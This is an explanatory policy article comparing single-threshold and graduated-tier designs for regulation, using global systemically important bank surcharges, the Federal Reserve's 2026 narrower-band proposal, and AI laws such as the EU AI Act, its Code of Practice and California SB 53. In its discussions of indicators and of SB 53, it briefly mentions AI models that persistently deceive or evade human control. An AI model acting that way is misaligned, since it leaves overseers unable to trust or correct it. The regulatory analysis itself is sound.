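# Single-threshold designation and graduated tiers of obligations for AI developers

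## What a single threshold and a graduated scale each do

Single-threshold designation and graduated tiers are two ways of deciding how much the law requires of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under a single threshold, lawmakers draw one line, and every company or AI model beyond it has the same extra obligations, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. Under graduated tiers, they draw several lines, each adding obligations. Under a third approach, continuous scaling, an obligation increases smoothly with the measured risk. Regulators of the world's largest banks use tiers. AI laws in the European Union and California mostly use one line or two, although the developers beyond those lines differ considerably in size and in what their models can do.

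A designation is a legal finding that a firm or model belongs to a class with extra obligations. Regulators usually reach it by comparing a number with a threshold, the value at which obligations change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives examples of thresholds from other areas of law. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain recordkeeping duties under federal labour law, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts online platforms under closer scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Revenue and user numbers are risk indicators in these rules, meaning measurable quantities that stand for something harder to measure.

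### Why lawmakers use indicators

Lawmakers care about how likely an AI model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Nobody can observe either directly, especially for a kind of harm that has not happened yet.

A law could instead name a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive, and impose duties on any model that has it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) identifies several problems with this approach. Researchers dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties may well emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. Worse, a developer that would incur duties by finding a dangerous property has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies but object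 to the one that most AI laws have chosen.

That proxy is training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers as it works through large amounts of data. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of work, not its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, and ten times as many to reach 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53. Chips run below full speed in real training, so the true numbers are higher.

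Compute is linked to risk through capability, and both links are loose. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, a regularity that researchers describe with "scaling laws". More capable models can do more damage, through misuse or because more people rely on them when they fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore rates compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, one step further removed than capability, which is also an imperfect proxy.

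A training-compute threshold is attractive for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and the companies that rent out the computers can check it. Capability tests and user numbers come only later, once a model exists and people use it. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could see which companies were scaling up, predict roughly what their next models would be able to do, and prepare, but also points to growing evidence that this is ceasing to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point with o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to work on an answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

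Sources disagree even about which computation to count. The AI Act's preamble includes generating artificial training data and fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that training after the initial run took 10 to 20 percent of the total, a share that is harder to ignore.

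Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter for picking out models that need a closer look. They think the safeguards a developer must then adopt should be based on better evidence than compute.

### Three shapes of rule

Whatever the indicator, a rule of this kind works like a mathematical function that turns the indicator's value into an amount of obligation. Kolber (2021) treats legal rules this way in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, an article mostly about criminal law. He calls a rule "smooth" if a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, and "bumpy" if a gradual change in the input sometimes changes the output dramatically and sometimes not at all.

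Suppose that a risk indicator *x* runs from 0 to 100, and that the obligation is a number of days, *d*, of outside testing that a developer must pay for each year. Lawmakers could write the rule in any of these shapes:

- One step: *d* is 0 when *x* is below 50, and 40 when *x* is 50 or more.
- A staircase: there are thresholds at 25, 50, 75 and 90, and each one that a developer reaches adds 10 days.
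- A slope: *d* = 0.4*x*, with no thresholds.

Developers at 49, 51 and 95 would then owe the following.

| Value of *x* | One step | Staircase | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 days | 10 days | 19.6 days |
| 51 | 40 days | 20 days | 20.4 days |
| 95 | 40 days | 40 days | 38 days |

The developers at 49 and 51 are nearly identical on the indicator. Their testing differs by forty days under the single step, ten under the staircase, and less than one under the slope. A large change in obligations that follows from a small change in the indicator is a cliff effect, which economists call a notch. Blinder and Rosen's *Notches* gives the example of public housing, where a household can lose the whole benefit at once when its income passes a limit. Slemrod's *Buenas notches* (2013) describes an American tax credit for retirement saving that gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 back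 half of what they saved, on savings of up to $2,000. At $30,001 the rate was 20 percent, so the extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

The single step requires 40 days of both a developer at 51 and a developer at 95, while the staircase requires 20 more days at 95 than at 51, and the slope about 18 more. The single step's flatness is easier to overlook than its cliff because there is no visible jump. It is a fault if *x* tracks risk well, since the requirement is then too light for the developer at 95. But if *x* is so crude that a regulator learns little more from a score of 95 than from a score of 51, 40 days for both may be sensible.

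A staircase still has jumps, but they are smaller and more numerous than with a single threshold. The American Gas Guzzler Tax, another of Slemrod's examples, rises in jumps as a car's fuel economy falls, even though fuel economy is continuous and fairly easy to measure, and its benefit to society changes gradually. The jumps average about $800 and reach $1,300. With a hundred steps of 0.4 days each, the staircase in the table would in practice be a slope.

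Shaviro (2010), discussing notches in taxes that are meant to make people pay for the harm they cause, suggests two reasons for using a step. Continuous measurement may be impossible or too expensive, or the outcome may not come in degrees, as when only one candidate can win an election. A duty to tell the government that a model exists likewise has no degrees, though a required number of days of testing does. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, think that tax law, at least, has far more sharp lines than such reasons require, and that sliding scales could often replace them.

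### Who is covered, and how much each must do

People arguing about thresholds often merge two decisions: coverage (which firms or models the rule applies to) and intensity (how much each covered firm must do). Lawmakers can set coverage with a single threshold and still let intensity rise by degrees.

In the example, they might exempt everyone below 50 and apply the slope above. The developer at 49 then owes nothing, the one at 51 owes 20.4 days and the one at 95 owes 38. The cliff at the entry line is half as high as before. They could also start the slope from zero at the line, with *d* = 0.8(*x* − 50), so that the developer at 51 owes less than a day and the one at 95 owes 36. This replaces the cliff with what Slemrod calls a kink, a point where the rate changes but the amount does not jump. Congress has made the same repair to a tax credit. In 2009 it gave first-time home buyers an $8,000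 credit that vanished above an income limit, and when it extended the credit in 2010 it made the credit shrink gradually as income rose.

Banking regulation combines a single threshold with graduated tiers. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard, *Global systemically important banks*, a bank qualifies as systemically important when its score for importance to the world financial system passes a cutoff. The score then determines which of several levels of extra capital the bank must hold.

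Someone who calls a single threshold crude may mean that it exempts dangerous firms, or that it demands the same of every firm it covers. Adding tiers above the threshold eases the second problem but not the first. Kaplow (2019) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, both because they are unregulated and because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them.

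According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government have mostly accepted that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced systems, though they give it different names. Agreeing on a category leaves open how demanding the obligations should be, and it is hard to place the entry line well without knowing what it triggers. Kolber imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and a person who has to mark where "tall" begins without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a high shelf or to play professional basketball. A legislator who has to define a "frontier" developer before anyone has settled what frontier developers must do faces much the same problem. A line that triggers a one-page notice can reasonably sit lower than one that triggers months of testing.

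### Models and companies

An obligation can attach to a model or to a company. The EU's upper class consists of models, whose providers have duties as a result. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather designate companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers companies based on the compute used to develop a model, and places them in its upper class based on revenue.

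The test for whether a law applies to a company can also be separate from what the law requires. A law could apply to a company because of one model's compute, but impose duties that cover everything risky the company does. The case for such broad duties is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may guard a powerful algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some, and the two together might be alarming even though neither is very alarming alone.

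Company-wide indicators can also single out the wrong companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that customary measures such as head count could miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, while including big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. Spending on AI research handles those big firms better because it excludes the rest of their business, but a developer that reached the frontier cheaply would still fall below the threshold.

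The total obligation under a graduated rule also depends on whether the rule applies to models or companies. A developer with three models, each at 45 on the invented indicator, owes nothing under a single threshold of 50 that applies to models. Under the slope, it owes 18 days for each model, or 54 in all, while a rival with a single model at 90 owes 36. It may or may not be right for the first developer to owe more. A company-based rule would have to settle this openly by specifying how several models combine into one score.

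### Why banks are the usual comparison

Banks and AI developers can both cause harm that falls largely on other people. The Basel Committee starts from the observation that a bank pursuing its own profit may rationally make choices that are bad for the financial system, because it ignores the cost to others, which economists call a negative externality. Similarly, if criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, most of the loss falls on patients who never dealt with the developer, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on prevention.

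Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. They imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations depend on, so that one successful attack on it could make systems fail across the economy. They also note that a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, which rarely happens to a medicine that has already left the factory. They think a deployed AI system is more like the bank's product because keeping it safe takes continuous monitoring.

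The comparison with large banks has limits. Large banks are a problem partly because they expect a government rescue and take more risk as a result, and the argument about AI does not depend on a similar effect. Bank capital is also a quantity, so a supervisor who wants slightly more of it can raise the requirement by half a percentage point. It is less clear how a regulator could make a similarly small change to the safety plan it requires.

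## How capital surcharges for the largest banks rise with a systemic score

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, who lose money before depositors and other creditors do. Regulators set the required amount as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which is the sum of the bank's loans and investments after each is multiplied by a factor for its riskiness. The Basel Committee calls banks with a systemic score above its cutoff global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Each G-SIB must hold a surcharge on top of the capital that every bank needs, based on a score that regulators recalculate every year.

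A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a surcharge of 1.5 percent needs $15 billion more of its shareholders' money than it would without the designation. It can still lend that money out. If it falls short of the surcharge, it faces limits on payments to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the American version of the rules.

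### From a share of world banking to a score

The Basel Committee's method looks at five aspects of a bank, each of which counts for a fifth of the score. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, lists them:

- Size: the bank's total exposures.
- Interconnectedness: how closely it is tied to other financial firms, and how many of them its failure could bring down.
- Substitutability: how hard it would be to replace its services, such as processing payments or holding securities for clients.
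- Complexity: how much it deals in instruments that are hard to price, such as privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).
- Cross-jurisdictional activity: how much it borrows and lends abroad.

Regulators measure these with indicators, of which the American version has twelve. For each indicator they divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks, which consists of the world's 75 largest and any others that the Basel Committee adds. The score is then:

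score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ sample total)

The weights add up to 1, and multiplying by 10,000 turns the result into basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The score measures the bank's share of global activity, while the surcharge is a percentage of its own risk-weighted assets.

A bank with 3 percent of the sample total on every indicator has a weighted share of 0.03, so it scores 300. Another bank might have 5 percent of the total for size, 4 percent for interconnectedness, 1 percent for substitutability, 2 percent for complexity and 3 percent for cross-border activity. It also scores 300, because those shares average 3 percent. The two banks could cause damage in quite different ways, but the surcharge does not depend on those differences.

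The American version makes one exception to the averaging: the substitutability category can contribute at most 100 points, which a bank reaches with 5 percent of the total. A bank that already dominates world payments therefore doesn't score higher if its share grows. The Federal Reserve estimates that the cap would limit the scores of five of the eight American G-SIBs under its proposed indicators.

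The score is relative because each bank's amount is divided by the sample total. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change.

### The buckets and the 2026 list

A bank becomes a G-SIB when its score reaches 130, meaning an average share of 1.3 percent. The Fed rounds scores to the nearest whole point, so the lowest qualifying score before rounding is 129.5. Starting at 130, each 100-point range is a bucket with its own surcharge.

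The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and supervisors from the major economies, publishes the resulting list every November. Its list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
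| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5: Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1: JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530 and above | 3.5% | none |

The bank in the example, with its score of 300, belongs in bucket 2 and owes 1.5 percent.

Only two banks changed buckets in 2026, as Gandel (2026) reported for Reuters. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher requirement, although the list uses data from the end of 2025. According to Portfolio, MUFG's lower requirement can apply at once unless the national authority delays it.

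The surcharges for the 29 G-SIBs on the list average about 1.34 percent. If regulators replaced the buckets with a single surcharge at that average, the requirement would rise by about a third of a percentage point for each of the 16 banks in bucket 1, more than half the list, and fall by almost 1.2 points for JPMorgan, the highest-scoring bank.

### Why the top bucket is empty

No bank is in bucket 5, and regulators intend to keep it that way. They use the empty bucket to discourage the largest banks from growing unchecked, as Portfolio explains. It is a deterrent because moving from bucket 4 to bucket 5 raises the surcharge by a full percentage point, compared with half a point for each step lower down the scale. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a full point means $10 billion in additional capital. Under the American rule, each further 100 points of systemic score above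 bucket 5 adds another percentage point.

If the scale stopped at bucket 4, JPMorgan could grow without facing a higher surcharge, just as a firm already above a single threshold can grow without taking on more obligations.

Bucket 5 is empty, but this is only weak evidence that the deterrent works. JPMorgan is the only bank in the bucket just below it, and American banks also face a second calculation that usually produces a higher surcharge. If JPMorgan already owed more than 3.5 percent under that calculation, a Basel score of 530 would not raise its requirement.

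### What every G-SIB must do, whatever its score

The surcharge is the only graduated part of the package. Portfolio describes three further sets of requirements for G-SIBs, and none of them depends on a bank's bucket.

Besides the capital surcharge, a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) must have enough bonds and other instruments that the authorities can write off or convert into shares when the bank is close to failing. This loss-absorbing debt makes investors bear the losses in place of taxpayers. Each G-SIB must also have a resolution plan, often called a living will, which sets out how the authorities could break up or wind down the bank without causing a panic. Senior officials from each bank's supervisors regularly review whether its plan would work. G-SIBs also face stricter supervision of their risk management, internal controls, and ability to collect data on their risks.

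A bank that scores 131 has all of these duties, just as JPMorgan does. The work surely differs, since a bank with complicated operations in many countries takes more planning to dismantle. But the living will requirement is no lighter for bucket 1 than for bucket 4. The system combines a single threshold with tiers, and the threshold triggers most of the duties.

This makes the entry line the most important boundary in the system for most banks. When a bank's score rises from 129 to 130, its G-SIB surcharge goes from zero to 1 percent, twice the increase between neighbouring buckets lower down the scale. The bank also becomes subject to the debt, planning and supervision requirements.

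The Fed proposes another duty that would begin at the same threshold. American G-SIBs would report many of their indicators as averages of daily or monthly values, while large banks outside the group would continue to report quarter-end figures. The Fed reasons that G-SIBs have the strongest incentive to manipulate the figures and the best systems for tracking them. Those are reasons to apply the duty to G-SIBs, but not to ask more of a bank in bucket 3 than of one in bucket 1.

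### The American second method

American regulators use two scoring methods. Method 1, which is essentially the Basel method, determines whether a bank is a G-SIB. Any bank that qualifies must also calculate its score under method 2, and the larger of the two resulting surcharges applies. The Federal Reserve reports that surcharges under method 2 are on average about twice as high as those under method 1. The 2.5 percent surcharge that the FSB lists for JPMorgan is therefore a minimum.

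Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows for short periods from sources less stable than ordinary depositors. These lenders may withdraw their money quickly in a crisis. The bank then has to sell assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices and spreads the losses to other firms holding similar assets.

Most of method 2 also differs from method 1 by measuring a bank against fixed amounts. The Fed converted the global totals for 2012 and 2013 into constant multipliers, so a bank's score depends only on its own business. The bank can then predict how far a given cut in its activities would lower its surcharge. Under method 1, the same cut might not lower the surcharge at all if every other bank in the sample shrank too.

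Fixed multipliers make scores predictable, but they do not adjust for inflation or economic growth. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 percent, while their method 1 scores fell by 3 percent. The Fed concludes that part of the rise in method 2 scores came from economic growth rather than from an increase in the danger these banks pose.

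Method 2 currently uses the same 100-point bands as method 1, starting at 130, and each band adds half a percentage point, with no double step at the top. A method 2 score of 329 gives a surcharge of 1.5 percent, and a score of 330 gives 2.0 percent. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that one-point difference raises required capital by $5 billion.

### Twenty-point bands

In March 2026 the Fed proposed to replace these bands with narrower ones. The lowest band would be wider than the rest, with a surcharge of 1.0 percent for any G-SIB that scored 189 or less. Each band above it would cover 20 points and add a tenth of a percentage point, so the surcharge would be 1.1 percent at a score of 190 and 1.2 percent at 210.

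| Method 2 score | Surcharge now | Surcharge as proposed | Change in capital on $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% | $2 billion less |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% | none |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% | $2 billion more |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% | $2 billion less |
| 380 | 2.0% | 2.0% | none |

Two banks with systemic scores of 329 and 330 now need $15 billion and $20 billion in capital to meet their surcharges. Under the proposal they would need $17 billion and $18 billion, so the gap would shrink from $5 billion to $1 billion.

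The change deliberately treats banks that now share a band less equally. At present, a bank scoring 230 and a bank scoring 329 face the same surcharge. With the narrower bands, their surcharges would differ by $4 billion.

Over a long stretch of the scale, the proposal would raise a growing bank's surcharge by the same amount as the current rules, but in smaller, more frequent steps. Under either set of bands, 100 points add half a percentage point to the surcharge, or $50 million of capital per point for a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. A bank of that size with a score of 235 can now add 94 points without a higher surcharge, but the 95th raises its capital requirement by $5 billion. Under the proposal, it would never be more than 20 points from the next increase, and that increase would be small.

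With narrower bands, the surcharge still rises in steps, but it comes close to the slope in the invented example of outside testing. The Federal Reserve calls this "a more continuous approach" and says it does not intend the narrower bands to change the overall level of the surcharge.

Two cliffs would remain. One is at the entry line, where a bank would go from no surcharge to at least 1 percent when its method 1 score reached 130. That is $10 billion on $1 trillion, ten times the new step between bands. The increase could be larger, because the newly designated bank would also have to calculate its method 2 surcharge, which might be higher.

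Method 1 would keep its 100-point bands because the Fed wants it to stay in line with the Basel standard and with other countries' rules. A bank must meet the larger of its two surcharges, so method 1 sets a floor, which rises in steps of at least half a percentage point. Suppose a bank has a method 2 surcharge of 1.8 percent and its method 1 score rises from 329 to 330. Its method 1 surcharge jumps from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, so its actual requirement rises from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. That one-point change in the score adds $2 billion to the requirement on $1 trillion. Such cases would be rare while method 2 surcharges were much higher than method 1 surcharges, and more common if the gap narrowed.

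### Scores that stop just below the line

The Fed's main evidence against wide bands is that banks' method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band, especially at the end of the year. Economists call this bunching, and it also occurs at thresholds in other industries.

With only eight American G-SIBs, a cluster just below a threshold can only be a handful of banks, and some of them might be there by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the score uses many indicators as they stand on 31 December, and several of them cover positions that a bank can easily trade. A bank that expects to finish the year at 332 can cut some of its derivatives in December, report 329 and build the positions up again in January. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, staying below 330 keeps its capital requirement $5 billion lower.

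Studies of year-end figures support this. The Fed cites Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), who found that American G-SIBs reduce the face value of their privately traded derivatives at year end by more than other banks do. The comparison with other banks helps to rule out a general holiday slowdown in trading as the explanation. Other studies cited in the proposal find that some foreign G-SIBs also report lower amounts at year end, and that this pattern can make some financial markets harder to trade in.

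The Federal Reserve estimates that using averages over the year would raise method 1 scores by 2 to 3 percent on average and method 2 scores by about 2 percent. For a bank at 329, 2 percent is between six and seven points. Correcting an error that small would not change the surcharge for a bank in the middle of a 100-point band, but it could raise the surcharge from 1.5 to 2.0 percent for a bank just below a boundary.

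The proposal would make this avoidance harder by averaging, because a bank would have to hold its positions down all year, which would make it less important to the system in reality. Narrower bands would make avoidance less profitable, because getting below a boundary would save $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Either change would help without the other. A regulator that had to rely on a snapshot would have more reason to want narrow bands than one with a good annual measure, which could accept wider ones.

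### Whether small steps make capital less predictable

The Fed chose wide bands in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's activities would not change its surcharge. Banks plan their dividends and lending years ahead, which is harder when the requirement moves with every small change in the score. In its 2026 proposal, the Fed asks for comments on this point.

The objection is right that narrower bands would change a bank's surcharge more often, but each change would be smaller. Suppose a bank's score rises by 10 points and was equally likely to start anywhere within its band. With 100-point bands, the bank has a one-in-ten chance of crossing a boundary and needing $5 billion more capital on $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. With 20-point bands, the chance is one in two, but the increase is only $1 billion. The average increase is $500 million in both cases.

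Narrower bands would therefore make surcharge changes five times as frequent and a fifth as large. A rare $5 billion jump is probably more disruptive for a bank's planners than smaller, more frequent changes, and it gives the bank a stronger reason to stay under a boundary. Surcharges may hold steady under wide bands partly because banks trim their business every December to avoid such a jump, so that their reported scores do not show how much their business varies over the year.

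A timing rule dampens the changes further. When a bank's calculated surcharge goes up, the increase is delayed by an extra year, but a decrease applies from the following January. In effect the bank must meet the lower of its last two calculated surcharges, so a score that rises for a single year and then falls back does not affect the requirement. The Fed gives the example of a bank with a 2.0 percent surcharge whose data for the end of 2026 produce a figure of 2.2 percent. The higher rate would not apply until January 2029, and if the data for the end of 2027 produced 2.1 percent, the surcharge would rise to 2.1 percent on that date instead.

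This weakens the objection a good deal, but it also means a bank can be more dangerous for a year without holding more capital.

### The argument over the proposal

The public argument has mostly been about how much capital the banks should hold, and much less about the size of the steps. The Fed's board voted 6–1 to publish the surcharge proposal and related capital rules, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Schroeder (2026) reported in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* that Barr called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the G-SIBs would save around $60 billion in capital.

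The savings come from two parts of the proposal that would lower the scores themselves. The Fed would divide most of the method 2 multipliers by 1.2 to allow for past economic growth, and it would reduce the weight of short-term funding from about 30 percent of the total score to 20 percent. After small increases from other changes, it expects method 2 scores to fall by 22 percent overall. The narrower bands alone would change a bank's method 2 surcharge by at most 0.2 percentage points, up for some banks and down for others, which is too little to explain the savings.

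A bank with a score of 600 has a surcharge of 3.0 percent today. The new bands alone would raise it to 3.1 percent. If the bank's score also fell by 22 percent, to 468, its surcharge would be 2.4 percent.

The Fed also compared its proposal with three alternatives, all with the narrower bands, that would cut method 2 scores by 17 to 33 percent overall. A regulator could narrow the bands without changing the total amount of capital, or cut the total and keep the wider bands. Agreeing with Barr about the amount of capital is therefore not a reason to oppose the narrower bands.

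The current rule divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, which favours banks with a lot of those assets. JPMorgan and Bank of America objected to a proposal to drop the division, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it, according to Volkova (2026) in *Clash of titans*. When the surcharge rises by degrees with the score, every detail of the formula is worth money to some bank, even one far from a boundary, whereas a single threshold gives only the firms close to it much reason to care about those details.

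As of early December 2026, the Fed had not adopted the new bands. In November it asked a federal judge to dismiss a lawsuit over the drafting of the capital rules, arguing that the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to finalize the surcharge framework shortly, but the Fed gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that bank executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

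## Where AI laws draw their lines and what each side must do

The bank rules have one entry threshold and several tiers above it. The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have only two thresholds each. Developers past the first have a few duties, and those past the second have many more. The EU bases both thresholds mainly on training compute, while the three states base the first on compute and the second on revenue.

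### The EU's basic duties

The AI Act's basic duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, puts the entry point at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at the upper line. Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

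- keep technical documentation of the model and show it to regulators on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to do so
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

None of this requires the provider to find out whether its model is dangerous.

A provider that releases its model under an open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is exempt from the first two duties until its model crosses the Act's upper line. The provider then takes on those two duties along with the heavier ones, so its obligations increase slightly more at that line than a closed developer's do.

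### The upper line at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act calls its upper class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

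California's SB 53 has no such flexibility, because its compute figure is part of the definition. CSIS describes a provision in an earlier draft that would have had the state's attorney general report to the legislature if developers behind the frontier turned out to pose catastrophic risks. The attorney general still could not have added those developers to the covered class without a new law, and the final text omits the provision.

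Article 55 gives providers in the EU's upper tier four more duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. These are the duties that address danger directly, and none of them applies below the upper threshold.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The counts include only models for which Epoch had an estimate, so the true numbers are probably higher. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

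This growth matters because every provider in the class has the same duties. The EU's Code of Practice details how a provider can meet them, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, speed up challenges to the presumption, consider thresholds based on capability, or say publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. If it does none of these, companies well behind the leaders will have to meet duties that the drafters wrote with the leaders in mind.

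### Lighter terms in the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it commits to a safety framework, a document describing how it will manage systemic risks. Before releasing a model, the provider also carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. After the assessment, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

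Some signatories can do all of this in less depth than others. Under the Code's preamble, scrutiny and paperwork should be in proportion to the risk, and the text includes several specific concessions.

The concessions for small and medium-sized firms are mostly administrative. Such a firm can give less detail in its model reports where its size and capacity require it. It can make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would normally set up a committee. Its board can check its risk management, where a larger company would have an internal audit function. It can also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation. But it still has to run the evaluations, and it cannot release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. That seems right if the upper class is meant to catch dangerous models, since having few employees doesn't make a developer's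 model less dangerous.

Another concession depends on the model. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model, if it meets three conditions:

- The provider can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on tests of general capability or of the capability behind that harm, apart from differences too small to matter.
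- No other known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must also know the model in detail, which usually means that it developed the model.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose it has fully assessed its best model and then releases a cheaper version that is weaker in general and no better at hacking, but is better at biology because of extra training on scientific papers. The company can skip independent outside evaluation for cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons. If the new model passes the comparison for every risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, which it must otherwise do for its most capable models. If the reference model later turns out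 not to be safe enough for that role, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The company makes this judgment itself but must justify it in its report. The main protections against lenient judgments are that the comparison rests on test scores and that the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty. These won't help much if the tests miss the capability that matters.

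The Code also exempts a model from its security measures if anybody can download a more capable one, because there is little reason to guard a model against theft when a better one is free. The threshold for this exemption rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, so more closed models become exempt without any decision by the Commission.

All these terms reduce the full set of duties for models or firms that seem to need fewer. Apart from the six-monthly reports, the Code adds no duties for the most dangerous models in the class.

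### California's two classes

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large.

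CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives several duties to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Each must:

- publish a short report with every new frontier model, stating its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, with a way to contact the developer
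- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, for example if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models
- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation, and inform them of that right.

A large frontier developer has all of these duties and must also:

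- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year
- add to each model report a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework
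- run an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns, and report on them to its directors every quarter.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

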